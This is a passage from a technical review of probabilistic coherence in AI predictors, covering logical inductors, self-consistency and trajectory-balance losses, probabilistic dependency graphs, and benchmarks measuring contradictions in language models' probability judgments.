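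A trader is a program that decides on each day n what to buy and sell, using the price history and computing time that grows at most polynomially with n. It exploits the market if its net worth in plausible worlds has a lower bound but grows over time without an upper bound. The logical induction criterion requires that no such trader can exploit the market, and a predictor that meets it is called a logical inductor.

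For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 0.5 forever and a trader buys one share a day. Until the theorem appears, there is a plausible world where the shares are worthless. If the theorem appears on day 10, the trader has risked at most 4.5 and gains 0.5 every day from then on, without limit. The criterion rules out this market. Unlike de Finetti's standard, however, it allows a trader to make a limited profit from knowing a digit of π before the market does.

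The algorithm that satisfies the criterion sets each day's prices in response to the traders' plans. With a single trader, an adjustment could raise the price of whatever the trader would buy and lower the price of whatever it would sell. The algorithm looks for prices that this adjustment would leave unchanged. At those prices the trader buys only at 1 and sells only at 0, so it cannot profit in any world.

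Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that these prices exist if the trader's orders vary continuously with the price. Without continuity, they might not exist. For example, if a sentence is true exactly when its own price is below 0.5, a trader could buy it below 0.5 and sell it otherwise, so it would trade at every price. If the trader's orders vary continuously, they must pass through zero as it switches from buying to selling. The algorithm only approximates these prices, but closely enough that the trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ on day n, or less than 1 in total.

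To handle every trader at once, the algorithm lists all programs paired with all polynomial time limits and brings in the kth trader on day k. It scales down each trader's orders so that the trader cannot lose more than a budget b, then combines the orders for every k and every whole-number b into a single trader, with weights of 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ. If any trader on the list could exploit the market, the combined trader could too, because the others can lose at most 2 in total. But at the market's prices, the combined trader always gains less than 1, so no trader on the list can exploit the market.

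### What logical inductors learn

Many properties follow from the criterion, and the proofs usually describe a trader that would profit if the property failed. For instance, the price of every sentence converges, because if a price kept moving between 0.4 and 0.6, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. The limiting prices also satisfy Gaifman's three conditions, so they are fully coherent.

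If a predictor only had to handle sentences that the axioms prove or disprove, it could meet that requirement by giving every sentence a probability of 0 until someone proved it. Logical inductors do better because they learn patterns before the proofs arrive. For example, a slow program might always return 0, 1 or 2 even though no general proof of this exists. Running it on a particular input n proves that it returns one of the three for that input, but the run may take far longer than n days. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a logical inductor's price on day n for the statement about input n still approaches 1 as n grows. Otherwise a trader could keep profiting by buying these statements at low prices and waiting for the proofs.

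The same applies to relations between statements. The sum of the prices of "it returns 0", "it returns 1" and "it returns 2" approaches 1, even while they do not show which of the three is true. If no efficient method can predict very distant digits of π, the price of the claim that such a digit is a 7 approaches 0.1 until the digit is calculated, although strict coherence forbids that price.

Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It finds each day's prices by searching through possible sets of prices one by one, and the number of traders it has to consider keeps growing.

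The guarantees also hold only in the limit. If someone set every price to 0 on day 23, the market would still satisfy the criterion, because mistakes on finitely many days cannot give a trader unlimited profit. No algorithm can calculate, for every theorem and every threshold below 1, a deadline after which the theorem's price stays above the threshold. Such an algorithm could be used to decide whether any statement is provable, which no algorithm can do in general. One would search for a proof while checking whether the statement's price was below any threshold after its deadline. One of these searches would always succeed, because the prices of unprovable statements settle below 1.

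Gaifman also proposed that a reasoner who sees more and more instances of a universal claim, eventually covering all of them, should become certain of the claim. Even with unlimited time, no computable method can always do this and also have probabilities that become coherent in the limit.

### Traders who can only combine a few bets

Dragonevskiy proposes a version that works with a finite set of statements. He limits the number of statements a trader can bet on at once, instead of its computing time. A trader at level 2 can bet on a statement and its negation, or on two wordings of the same statement. At level 3 it can also bet on groups of three, such as two statements and their conjunction, or "A is taller than B", "B is taller than C" and "A is taller than C".

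A level-k trader makes its largest guaranteed profit by betting on the permitted group of up to k answers that is, on its own, furthest from coherence. It therefore tests only local consistency, meaning whether each permitted group is coherent by itself. Raising k or adding questions never reduces the available profit. When k equals the total number of statements and the trader may bet on any group, the profit equals the full arbitrage profit.

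For any fixed k, the check takes polynomial time. One hundred statements contain 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, and a triple involves at most eight worlds. But the work grows rapidly as k increases, and the same hundred statements contain about 1.7 × 10¹³ groups of ten.

Nilsson's numbers show what a test of pairs can miss:

| Answers tested | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Front 0.8, rain 0.3 | None, since any combination is possible | Passes |
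| Front 0.8, "no front or rain" 0.6 | At least one is true, so the sum must be at least 1 | Passes at 1.4 |
| Rain 0.3, "no front or rain" 0.6 | Rain implies the other, so it cannot be more probable | Passes |
| All three | Rain must be at least 0.8 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.4 | Fails at 0.3 |

A bettor limited to two of the three statements cannot guarantee a profit. A bettor who can use all three sells a third of a ticket on the front and a third on "no front or rain", and buys a third of a ticket on rain. This brings in (0.8 + 0.6 − 0.3) / 3, or about 0.367. The bettor will owe at most 1/3, which leaves a guaranteed profit of about 0.033.

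No fixed level is enough for every set of statements. If at most one of k + 1 events can happen and each is given a probability of 1/k, the probabilities of any k of them add up to 1, so every test at level k passes, but the probabilities of all k + 1 add up to more than 1. For example, with ten events at 1/9 each, every group of nine is coherent, but the ten probabilities sum to about 1.11.

The tests take little computation only if the program already knows how the statements in each group are related. Three arithmetical claims have at most eight combinations of truth values, but working out which of these are possible may require a proof that nobody has found. Dragonevskiy avoids this during training by generating statements from templates, so the possible combinations are known in advance. In ordinary text, the relations have to be identified first, which brings back the problem of logical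 omniscience.

### Training on a sample of the constraints

A coherence penalty can therefore cover only a small part of what coherence requires. If a training run checked a million groups of ten statements drawn from a set of a hundred, it would cover about one in 17 million of the possible groups. Choosing statements that are likely to be related would make better use of the checks, but any group left unchecked could still contain a contradiction.

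The theorem about logical inductors doesn't close this gap. It depends on setting prices against every efficient trader, whereas training exposes a network to a limited number of bets and adjusts parameters that all its answers share. These adjustments might spread coherence to statements that never appeared together in training, or they might fix one contradiction but create another.

Whether coherence generalises is thus an empirical question. Dragonevskiy predicts that a model trained against traders at level k will become more coherent on new examples of patterns at that level or below, but not on patterns at level k + 1. In his first experiment, a model trained on pairs was more coherent than a comparison model on one untrained pattern involving three statements, but showed no clear improvement on another.

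## Theory: training losses that are smallest at the Bayesian posterior

Many distributions are coherent, but only one of them is the Bayesian posterior. To train a predictor to match the posterior, the loss must be smallest only there. Bengio and colleagues make this a requirement for Scientist AI. Several known losses have this property, provided that training holds some of the probabilities fixed.

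### A loss from Bayes' rule

Suppose the prior probability that a storm is forming offshore is 0.3. A barometer falls with probability 0.8 if a storm is forming and 0.2 if not (these two numbers are called likelihoods). The barometer falls, and a predictor gives 0.8 to "a storm is forming" and 0.2 to "no storm is forming". It has confused the probability of the evidence given the storm with the probability of the storm given the evidence. Its answers still add to 1, so comparing them with each other does not reveal the mistake.

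Comparing them with the prior and the likelihoods does. Rearranging Bayes' rule gives

P(E) = P(H) P(E | H) / P(H | E).

The left side is the overall probability of the evidence, which does not depend on the hypothesis, so the right side must be the same for every hypothesis.

| | Prior × likelihood | Divided by the predictor's answer | Divided by the true posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storm | 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 | 0.24 / 0.8 = 0.30 | 0.24 / 0.632 = 0.38 |
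| No storm | 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 | 0.14 / 0.2 = 0.70 | 0.14 / 0.368 = 0.38 |

The predictor's answers in one row imply that the barometer had a 30 percent chance of falling, while those in the other row imply a 70 percent chance. A training loss can penalise this gap without using whether there was a storm, for example by squaring the difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities. This loss falls to zero as the answer for the storm moves from 0.8 to 0.632, and rises again if the answer drops further.

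The gap is a reliable guide only if the answers add up to 1 and training compares every hypothesis that could be true. Answers of 0.48 and 0.28 also give equal ratios (0.5 in both rows), but they sum to only 0.76. A hypothesis left out of the comparison could have any ratio.

Most importantly, the prior and the likelihoods have to stay fixed. If training can also change the prior, it can keep the wrong answer of 0.8 and raise the prior to 0.5, which makes both ratios 0.5. If it can change the likelihoods, it can set them to 0.84 and 0.09, which makes both ratios 0.315. It could also make the barometer equally likely to fall whether or not a storm is coming and leave the probability of a storm at 0.3, as if the reading carried no information. All of these changes make the probabilities coherent and the loss zero, but none gives the right answer of 0.632.

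### Self-consistency losses

Statisticians already train neural networks with this loss, in a field called amortized Bayesian inference. A scientist has a model with unknown parameters θ, such as how cautiously a person makes decisions, and wants the posterior over θ given data Y. Traditional methods can take hours for each dataset. In the amortized approach, a network trains on simulated pairs of θ and Y, then estimates the posterior for a new dataset almost instantly.

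The usual loss is the log score of the network's distribution, q(θ | Y), at the parameters that produced each simulated dataset. With unlimited simulations and a flexible enough network, this loss is smallest when q is the posterior. With limited simulations, q can be badly wrong, especially for real data unlike anything the simulator produced.

Schmitt, Ivanova and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Self-Consistency for Data-Efficient Amortized Bayesian Inference*, added a second term to the loss:

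L(Y) = Var over θ of log [ p(θ) p(Y | θ) / q(θ | Y) ].

The variance is zero when the ratio is the same for every θ. For the storm, with both hypotheses weighted equally, the variance is about 0.18. The loss can be computed without P(Y), which would require a sum or integral over all possible parameters and often takes too much computation.

If the ratio equals a constant c everywhere, then q(θ | Y) = p(θ) p(Y | θ) / c. The probabilities in q must add up to 1, so c must equal P(Y), and q is the posterior. This argument requires the sampled values of θ to cover every value that the posterior allows. Schmitt and colleagues draw them from the network's own current estimate, because the values that the network wrongly gives a high probability can distort the ratio most. That estimate is very poor at the start of training, so they recommend setting the term's weight to zero at first and increasing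 it later.

The self-consistency loss does not use the true parameters, so it also works on real data whose parameters are unknown. Mishra, Habermann and colleagues (2025) proved in *Robust Amortized Bayesian Inference with Self-Consistency Losses on Unlabeled Data* that, when the prior and likelihood are known, only the posterior minimises this loss. This holds for data from any source, so adding the self-consistency loss to the usual loss does not change the minimum.

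In one experiment, the network was trained on simulated data centred on 0 to infer the mean of a normal distribution. The standard network failed for observations centred on 2 or more, where it assigned almost no uncertainty to its estimates. A network also trained on 32 unlabelled observations centred on 3 was nearly perfect there and remained accurate further out.

The loss leads the network to the posterior of the model the scientist wrote down, even if that model misdescribes the world and its posterior is misleading.

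The guarantee no longer holds when a network also has to learn the likelihood. Mishra and colleagues give the same counterexample as the uninformative barometer, in which the loss is zero because the posterior equals the prior and the likelihood is the same for all parameters. They therefore kept the usual loss on simulated data to tie both networks to the simulator, and found that combining the two losses still helped.

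Kucharský, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Accuracy of Amortized Model Comparison with Self-Consistency*, found less consistent benefits. They let the self-consistency loss adjust only the posterior network, so that training could not reduce the loss by changing the likelihood, but the posterior network can still inherit the likelihood network's errors.

One of their tests used data from 17 people who had to decide quickly whether strings of letters were words. The researchers estimated the probability of each person's responses under each of two models of decision-making, and compared these estimates with those from a slow but accurate method. With a known likelihood and self-consistency training on all 17 people, the estimates were almost exact. When they trained on only ten people, the estimates for the other seven improved, but by less. With a learned likelihood, self-consistency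 training did not help.

They also tested a setting closer to the storm example, in which one network estimates the probabilities of competing hypotheses directly and another estimates how probable the data are under each hypothesis. On data unlike the simulations, this approach was inaccurate with or without the self-consistency loss. Predictors that work with ordinary language could have the same problem. Nobody has a formula for the probability of a newspaper article given that a minister resigned, so such a predictor would have to learn its likelihoods.

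Even with a known likelihood, networks can become worse on earlier datasets as they train on new ones. Mishra, Kucharský and Bürkner (2026) found this in *Unsupervised Continual Learning for Amortized Bayesian Inference*, where they trained networks on simulations and then on one real dataset after another, using only the self-consistency loss on the real data. The correct posteriors minimise the loss on all the datasets, but each stage of training included only the newest one. Mixing in stored observations from earlier datasets reduced the problem without moving the loss's minimum. Penalising changes to important parameters also helped, but such a penalty can move the minimum away from the posterior.

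### Trajectory balance

Generative flow networks (GFlowNets) use a closely related loss to produce complex objects one step at a time, such as molecules built from smaller blocks. Each finished object x has a positive reward R(x), and the network should produce objects with probability proportional to their rewards. If "storm" has a reward of 0.24 and "no storm" has a reward of 0.14, a GFlowNet should choose "storm" 63.2 percent of the time, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learning system, which learns to maximise reward, would always choose it.

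Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Trajectory balance*, proposed a loss for a complete sequence of steps:

L = ( log [ Z × P_F / (R(x) × P_B) ] )².

P_F is the probability that the network takes these steps, and Z is a learned estimate of the total reward of all objects. When several sequences lead to the same object, as when a molecule can start from either of two blocks, P_B divides the object's reward among them. If each of the two sequences gets half, the loss is zero only when each has probability R(x) / (2Z), so together they give the molecule its correct probability of R(x) / Z.

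A sentence can be written from left to right in only one way, so P_B is 1 for text. The loss is then zero when R(x) / P_F equals Z for every x. If the reward is prior times likelihood, this is the rule from the storm example, with Z in place of P(E). For the answers 0.8 and 0.2, the best single value of Z is about 0.46, halfway between 0.30 and 0.70 on a logarithmic scale, and the average loss is 0.18, the same as the variance. At the posterior, Z is 0.38 and the loss is zero.

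Whitammer and colleagues proved that if the loss is zero for every complete sequence, the network produces objects with probability proportional to their rewards. Fully minimising the average loss achieves this if the training distribution gives every sequence some probability. In practice, a network is trained on a limited sample, in which some probable objects may rarely appear. *Avoid What You Know* (2026) gives an example in which a GFlowNet keeps sampling a region it has already learned and misrepresents other regions of high probability.

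In *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models*, Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023) trained language models with a related loss that compares parts of a sequence as well as the whole. They first asked a model with six billion parameters for a random integer between 0 and 100. Its answers were far from uniform, with a divergence of 3.37. Reinforcement learning taught it to give valid numbers but left them skewed, because every valid number earned the same reward. Training with the GFlowNet loss cut the divergence to about 0.0001.

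Hu and colleagues then treated a model's reasoning as a hidden variable. In one example, the input is the review "A deeply moving storyline", the reasoning is "This review expresses personal feelings", and the answer is "subjective". The posterior over possible chains of reasoning is proportional to the joint probability that the language model gives to the input, reasoning and answer. This joint probability is easy to compute for one chain but not to sum over all of them. Hu and colleagues used it as the reward and trained the model to sample chains in proportion to it. With ten labelled examples, this improved accuracy at recognising subjective sentences by 10.9 percentage points over standard training on the labels.

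These chains follow a posterior defined by the language model's own probabilities, so any mistakes in those probabilities carry over to the target. The target is a posterior only when the reward is prior times likelihood. *Latent Thought Flow* (2026), which trains models to reason in strings of numbers instead of words and to decide how long to reason, uses a different reward. According to *Latent Path Exploration via Potential-Guided Subtrajectory Balance* (2026), that reward combines answer quality with a penalty for computation. The loss would then favour short, useful chains, whether or not they are the most probable explanations of the answer.

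### Measuring inconsistency in a graph of beliefs

The losses so far compare a few probabilities connected by one equation. A predictor that answers questions in ordinary language has many sources of information, which can conflict in many ways. *Probabilistic Dependency Graphs* (Richardson and Halpern, 2021) introduced a way to record these conflicts before resolving them.

In their example, a traveller called Grok assigns probability 0.95 to guns being illegal in the district she is visiting. After talking with locals, she assigns probability 0.1 to "floomps" being illegal. She later decides that "floomp" is probably another word for gun, and assigns probability 0.92 to guns being legal if floomps are. Her two beliefs about floomps imply that guns are legal with probability at least 0.9 × 0.92 = 0.828, but her initial probability for this was 0.05.

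A Bayesian network, the standard graph for probabilities, always represents a single coherent distribution, so Grok would have to revise her beliefs immediately. A probabilistic dependency graph can hold all her beliefs at once, even when they conflict. Its points are variables, and each arrow carries the probabilities of one variable given another and a weight β that expresses confidence in them. Grok can add the new arrow, notice the conflict, and look up the law before deciding which belief to give up.

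To measure the conflict, one proposes a single distribution μ over all the variables and adds up how far it departs from each arrow:

cost(μ) = Σ β × average over x of KL( μ(Y | x), p(Y | x) ).

The sum runs over the arrows, each of which gives probabilities p for Y when X has the value x. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from μ to p, averaged using the probabilities that μ gives to the values of X. The inconsistency of the graph is the smallest value of this sum over all distributions μ. It is zero if some μ matches every arrow.

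Suppose two equally trusted sources give rain probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5. The best compromise takes the geometric mean for rain, √(0.6 × 0.5) = 0.5477, and for no rain, √(0.4 × 0.5) = 0.4472, then scales them to add up to 1, which gives rain a probability of about 0.5505. The KL divergence of this compromise from each source is about 0.005 nats (natural-log units), so the total inconsistency is about 0.0102 nats. The log-score repair of a predictor that gives 0.6 to rain and 0.5 to no rain produces the same numbers, because a probability of 0.5 for no rain implies 0.5 for rain.

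With three times as much weight on the source that gives 0.6, the compromise moves to about 0.575, and with infinite weight it has to be 0.6. Adding an arrow or increasing confidence in one never reduces the inconsistency.

Richardson (2022) proved in *Loss as the Inconsistency of a Probabilistic Dependency Graph* that many familiar losses are special cases of this inconsistency. If a model gives rain a probability of 0.6 and it certainly rains, the inconsistency is −log 0.6, or about 0.51, which is the log score. For a whole dataset, the records are given infinite confidence. If it rained on 60 percent of days and the model always gives rain a probability of 0.5, the inconsistency is about 0.020. The average log score, or cross-entropy, is 0.693, of which 0.673 comes from the variability of the weather itself. The model cannot reduce that part, so minimising either the inconsistency or the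 cross-entropy gives the same result.

Squared error appears when the outcome is a number. Suppose one source gives tomorrow's temperature as 20 degrees and another as 22, both with normally distributed errors of the same size. The best compromise is centred on 21 degrees, and its disagreement with the two sources is proportional to the square of the two-degree difference. Richardson argues that developers should therefore choose a model of what they believe, and how firmly, rather than a loss by taste or trial and error.

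The confidence weights also determine whether resolving an inconsistency leads to the posterior. In the storm example, suppose the prior and likelihoods have infinite confidence and one more arrow represents the predictor's answers. The only distribution with a finite penalty is the one that the prior and likelihoods define. The answer of 0.8 adds 0.38 × 0.0758, or about 0.029, to the inconsistency, which can be removed only by changing the answer to 0.632. If all the arrows had equal confidence and training could change any of them, it could remove the inconsistency by moving the prior and likelihoods towards the wrong answer.

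### Resolving one part at a time

Computing the inconsistency of a large graph is NP-hard in general. Samiei, Shakerinava and colleagues (2026), in *Local Inconsistency Resolution*, proposed an algorithm that works on small parts of it. Each round has four steps:

1. Choose which arrows to attend to, and how much weight to give each one.
2. Choose which parameters may change, and how freely.
3. Find the distribution that best fits the chosen arrows, and compute its cost.
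4. Change the permitted parameters in the direction that lowers this cost.

The algorithm then chooses a new focus and repeats. Very different procedures are instances of it, depending on what may change. For an image classifier, the graph contains an image, a label, and the network connecting them, and the algorithm can reduce the same inconsistency by changing any one of them. Changing the network to fit the image and label is ordinary training, changing the label is prediction, and changing the image produces an adversarial example, which is a picture altered so that the network gives it the wrong label.

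Samiei and colleagues show that their algorithm can also reproduce expectation-maximization, a standard method for fitting models with hidden variables. Expectation-maximization alternates between updating the probabilities of the hidden variables and updating the model. GFlowNets are another instance of the algorithm, but with a slightly different loss that divides the squared term by the sequence length. This version generally learned faster at first in small test problems.

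Resolving inconsistency in part of a graph can increase the total inconsistency. Suppose three equally trusted sources give rain probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3, with a total inconsistency of about 0.099. In one round, we consider only the first two sources and may change only the second, so we move it from 0.5 to 0.6. The first two now agree, but the total inconsistency rises to about 0.128 because the second is further from the third.

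Samiei and colleagues acknowledge that fixing one inconsistency can create others outside the algorithm's focus, and that some inconsistencies cannot be detected with a narrow focus. They leave open the conditions under which the algorithm converges. As with tests of pairs and triples, low inconsistency in the part the algorithm attends to does not show that the whole is consistent.

They tested the algorithm on randomly generated graphs with four to seven variables. It reduced the inconsistency on all of them, whether it attended in each round to every arrow, a random half of the arrows, or the arrows around one variable. Every arrow could change in these tests, so no fixed prior and likelihood defined a correct posterior. They point out that making every belief uniform would instantly remove all inconsistency but also destroy the information, so they also measured how far the best-fitting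 distribution had moved.

The algorithm also cannot determine which beliefs should change. In another of their examples, a person's beliefs, preferences and actions conflict. The person can resolve the conflict by choosing a better action, by becoming content with the situation, or by believing the world is already as they want it. The last is wishful thinking, and to prevent it, something has to hold the beliefs about the world fixed while the action changes.

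### Next-token training on authors who disagree

Dragonevskiy proved that even a language model that perfectly matches the distribution of its training text can contradict itself when asked the same question in different ways.

Suppose half of a collection of text comes from an author who always asserts that the mayor took a bribe, and half from an author who always denies it. The first author uses British spelling in 70 percent of articles, the second uses it in 30 percent, and both use American spelling in the rest. If a passage has British spelling, there is a 0.7 probability that the first author wrote it. A perfectly trained model therefore gives the bribe a probability of 0.7 when the question has British spelling and 0.3 when it has American spelling.

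In general, if the spelling matches the author with probability (1 + ρ) / 2, the two answers are (1 + ρ) / 2 and (1 − ρ) / 2. They differ by ρ, which measures the correlation between style and author. Here ρ is 0.4, so the answers are 0.7 and 0.3. More data or a larger model cannot close this gap, because those answers are the exact optimum.

A bettor can sell a ticket on the bribe for 0.70 when the question uses British spelling and buy the same ticket for 0.30 when it uses American spelling. The payouts cancel, so the bettor keeps 0.40 whether or not the mayor is guilty. This is the guaranteed profit ρ in Dragonevskiy's theorem, and it takes a total stake of two units, one for each ticket. The arbitrage profit is calculated with a total stake of at most one unit, or half a ticket on each side, so it is ρ / 2 = 0.20.

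With British spelling, the model assigns probability 0.7 to the bribe and 0.3 to its denial, and with American spelling it assigns 0.3 and 0.7. Each pair of probabilities is coherent by itself. The contradiction appears only in a comparison between the two spellings, and the training loss doesn't include one.

Dragonevskiy agrees that the model has done nothing irrational, since spelling is evidence about who wrote a passage and a Bayesian should use all the evidence. But he argues that the person asking the question chooses the spelling, and this choice carries no information about the mayor. The model cannot learn from training on text that the situation has changed. By "defect" he means a mismatch between imitating a collection of text and answering questions, not an error in Bayesian reasoning.

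The reply works only for questions that mean the same thing. Wording can be informative, for instance when a patient describes symptoms in technical terms because a doctor has already made a diagnosis. Dragonevskiy therefore applies the test only to wordings that the people deploying the model have declared equivalent, a judgement that someone must make before training can penalise differences between the answers.

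A penalty for different answers would remove the contradiction, but it would not make the shared answer a posterior probability that the mayor took a bribe. If a strong penalty made the two answers equal while the log score stayed in the loss, both would be 0.5, because half of the text asserts that he took one. If three quarters of the text asserted it, both would be 0.75, even if all the authors had copied the same rumour. To estimate the posterior, a predictor would need a prior for the mayor's guilt and likelihoods for what each author would write if the mayor were guilty or innocent.

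## Measurements: do language models' probabilities agree with each other?

A model trained only to imitate text can contradict itself, as in the example of the mayor and the two spellings. To measure how often current models do this, and by how much, researchers ask a model logically related questions and compare the probabilities it gives. They ask each question in a separate conversation so that the model cannot adjust one answer to fit another. They need to know how the questions relate to each other, but not the right answers.

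### Early tests

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) looked for mistakes in systems that no human is good enough to grade. They started with Leela Chess Zero, a chess program far stronger than any person. They rotated or mirrored the board in positions where this makes no difference to the game. The change occasionally altered the program's estimate of a player's winning chances drastically, in one case by 69 percent.

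They then put 380 forecasting questions, in 1,220 versions, to two OpenAI models of the time. The table shows how often the answers strongly violated each of four rules.

| Rule | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation add up to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrases get the same probability | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Quantities such as sports records move in only one direction | 42.0% | 16.0% |
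| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The rows are not directly comparable, because each rule had its own scale. A strong violation of the negation rule meant that P(A) + P(not A) differed from 1 by more than 0.2. For Bayes' rule, a difference of 0.04 between P(A | B) P(B) and P(B | A) P(A) was enough. When Fluri and colleagues asked identical questions four times, random variation accounted for less than a fifth of the strong violations they had found with paraphrases.

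Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, borrowed their test from psychology. They asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo and two versions of Meta's LLaMA-2 about 24 pairs of events, such as rain and cold on a random day in England, and combined the answers into sums that should equal zero. One of these is

P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) = 0.

The sums were above zero when they had more added terms than subtracted ones, and the excess grew with the imbalance, as it does in people. Larger models' sums were closer to zero, but no model was coherent.

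Zhu and Griffiths favour an explanation that psychologists call the Bayesian Sampler. A reasoner imagines N cases, counts how many contain the event, and moves the result towards 0.5 because a small sample is unreliable. If the underlying probability is θ, the average answer is

(Nθ + β) / (N + 2β),

where β sets the strength of the pull. With N = 10 and β = 1, underlying probabilities of 0.3 for A, 0.2 for "B and not A" and 0.5 for "A or B" become 0.333, 0.25 and 0.5. The first two now exceed the third by 0.083. But the same pull turns 0.3 and 0.7 for an event and its negation into 0.333 and 0.667, which still add up to 1. A model that worked this way would pass every negation check and fail others. Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge that their data cannot rule out a rival theory, in which the errors come from random noise.

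### Putting contradictions on one scale

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2025) extended the list to ten rules and measured violations of all of them in the same unit.

| Rule | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 |
| Paraphrase | P(A) = P(A in other words) |
| Consequence | P(A) ≤ P(B) if A implies B |
| And | P(A and B) is at most the smaller of P(A) and P(B), and at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 |
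| Or | P(A or B) is at least the larger of P(A) and P(B), and at most P(A) + P(B) |
| And-or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B) |
| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) |
| Conditional | P(A) P(B given A) = P(A and B) |
| Double conditional | P(A) P(B given A) P(C given A and B) = P(A and B and C) |
| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(B) P(A given B) + P(not B) P(A given not B) |

The unit is a guaranteed profit, but the bettor trades under different terms from those in de Finetti's theorem. A market maker opens at the model's probabilities and changes its prices as the bettor trades. Moving the price of an event from p to q earns the bettor log q − log p if the event happens. For answers a and b about an event and its negation, the largest guaranteed profit is

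V = −2 log( √(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b) ).

The rain forecast of 0.6 and 0.5 yields a profit of 0.0102, and moving to the closest coherent forecast would improve its log score by the same amount. Paleka and colleagues count profits of 0.01 or more as violations, so this forecast is narrowly a violation. The measure is stricter for probabilities near 0 and 1. Answers of 0.89 and 0.01 have a sum that is also 0.1 away from 1, but they yield a profit of 0.057.

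Their second measure allows for noise by comparing the model to a hypothetical coherent forecaster who simulates the future 400 times and reports how often each event occurs. Such a forecaster's answers would contradict each other slightly by chance, so only a gap of more than 2.58 standard deviations counts as inconsistent. Answers of 0.5 and 0.59 for an event and its negation narrowly pass, and 0.5 and 0.6 fail.

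The questions came from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold Markets and from news articles, and all concerned events after the models' training data ended. GPT-4o combined them into related sets. A model first rated how relevant the questions in each pair were to each other, to avoid absurd combinations such as SpaceX's value given Sri Lanka's rice harvest. Another model call rejected sets that lacked the intended logical relation. On the questions from forecasting sites, o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, failed the negation check 58 percent of the time.

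These checks test one rule at a time. Andrews and Sarkar instead computed the arbitrage profit for a whole set of answers. They showed each model a stock's previous 60 daily returns, divided by their standard deviation, and asked about the next day's return on the same scale. Four ranges (below −1, −1 to 0, 0 to 1, and 1 or above) and their combinations make 14 events. The model answered each question in a separate session. They collected 365,100 answers from 15 models, using 100 stock-days (a particular stock on a particular date) and many variations on the questions.

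In one especially incoherent case, a model gave these probabilities:

| Next day's return | Probability | Bet |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to 0 | 0.4000 | Buy a third of a ticket |
| 0 to 1 | 0.3833 | Buy a third of a ticket |
| −1 to 1 | 0.8167 | Sell a third of a ticket |

The first two ranges make up the third, so their probabilities should add up to 0.8167, but they add up to 0.7833. The bettor pays 0.7833 / 3 = 0.2611 and receives 0.8167 / 3 = 0.2722. Whatever the stock does, the payouts cancel and the bettor keeps 0.0111.

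The average arbitrage profit per unit of stake ranged from 0.002 for OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. This profit equals the largest correction needed to reach the closest coherent forecast, so Mistral's answers required moving some probability by about 20 percentage points on average, and those of GPT-OSS-120B by about 0.2 points. Even the lower figure is well above the 0.00005 that rounding could produce.

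The same method works for questions that nobody can grade for years. When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about single-day returns two, five and ten years ahead, average profits were between 0.007 and 0.008.

### Inferring something unstated

Potash asked whether models obey the law of total probability when they infer a latent statement from evidence. Scientist AI would need to do something close to this, because it would sometimes answer a question by averaging over possible explanations.

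In one of his items, sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close. Careful sources are right 85 percent of the time and careless ones 55 percent. The model sees how often some of the sources were right in the past, but not which kind each one is. It answers these questions in separate calls:

| Question | Correct probability |
|---|---|
| Will the plant close? | 0.307 |
| Is the Vigoum Gazette careful? | 0.258 |
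| Is it careless? | 0.742 |
| Will the plant close, if the Gazette is careful? | 0.114 |
| Will the plant close, if the Gazette is careless? | 0.374 |

The last four answers imply a probability for the first question: 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. Potash calls this the decomposition and compares it with the model's direct answer. The residual is the difference between them in log-odds,

r = logit(direct answer) − logit(decomposition), where logit(p) = log( p / (1 − p) ).

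If a model answers 0.35 directly but its other answers imply 0.307, the residual is 0.195 in log-odds. Near a probability of 0.5, a residual of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. Log-odds give more weight to differences near 0 and 1, so Potash treats answers below 0.01 as 0.01 and answers above 0.99 as 0.99.

A residual can mean either that the model's answers change with the wording or that they conflict however one asks. Potash therefore asked some items in three wordings. Residuals of 0.3, 0 and −0.3 would suggest instability, while 0.3 each time would suggest a lasting contradiction. To separate the two, he averaged each item's residual over the wordings, giving r̄, and estimated the variance between wordings, σ². The persistent residual is

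√( average of r̄² − σ²/3 ),

or zero if the difference is negative. The subtraction removes the noise that remains after averaging three answers.

| Model | Average size of residual | Persistent residual | Rewording noise (σ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08* | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.34 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27* | 0.30 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
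| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28* | 0.50 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.53 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35* | 0.64 |

An asterisk marks a persistent residual whose 95 percent confidence interval excludes zero. Persistent residuals can exceed the averages in the first column because squaring gives more weight to a few large contradictions.

Direct answers from GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from the models' own decompositions by less than 2 percentage points on average. Gemini and GLM had the same average residual, but Gemini's contradictions persisted across wordings, whereas most of GLM's came from instability. Averaging several answers to the same question would therefore help GLM more than Gemini. A fixed correction would do little to reduce the persistent contradictions, because their direction varies from item to item. Haiku's direct answers tended to be higher than its decompositions,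 and Gemini's tended to be lower.

The models did well when an item included every number and required only a short calculation. They did worst when a claim had several parts and the evidence was given in words, such as "most sources are careful". On those items the average residual was 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku.

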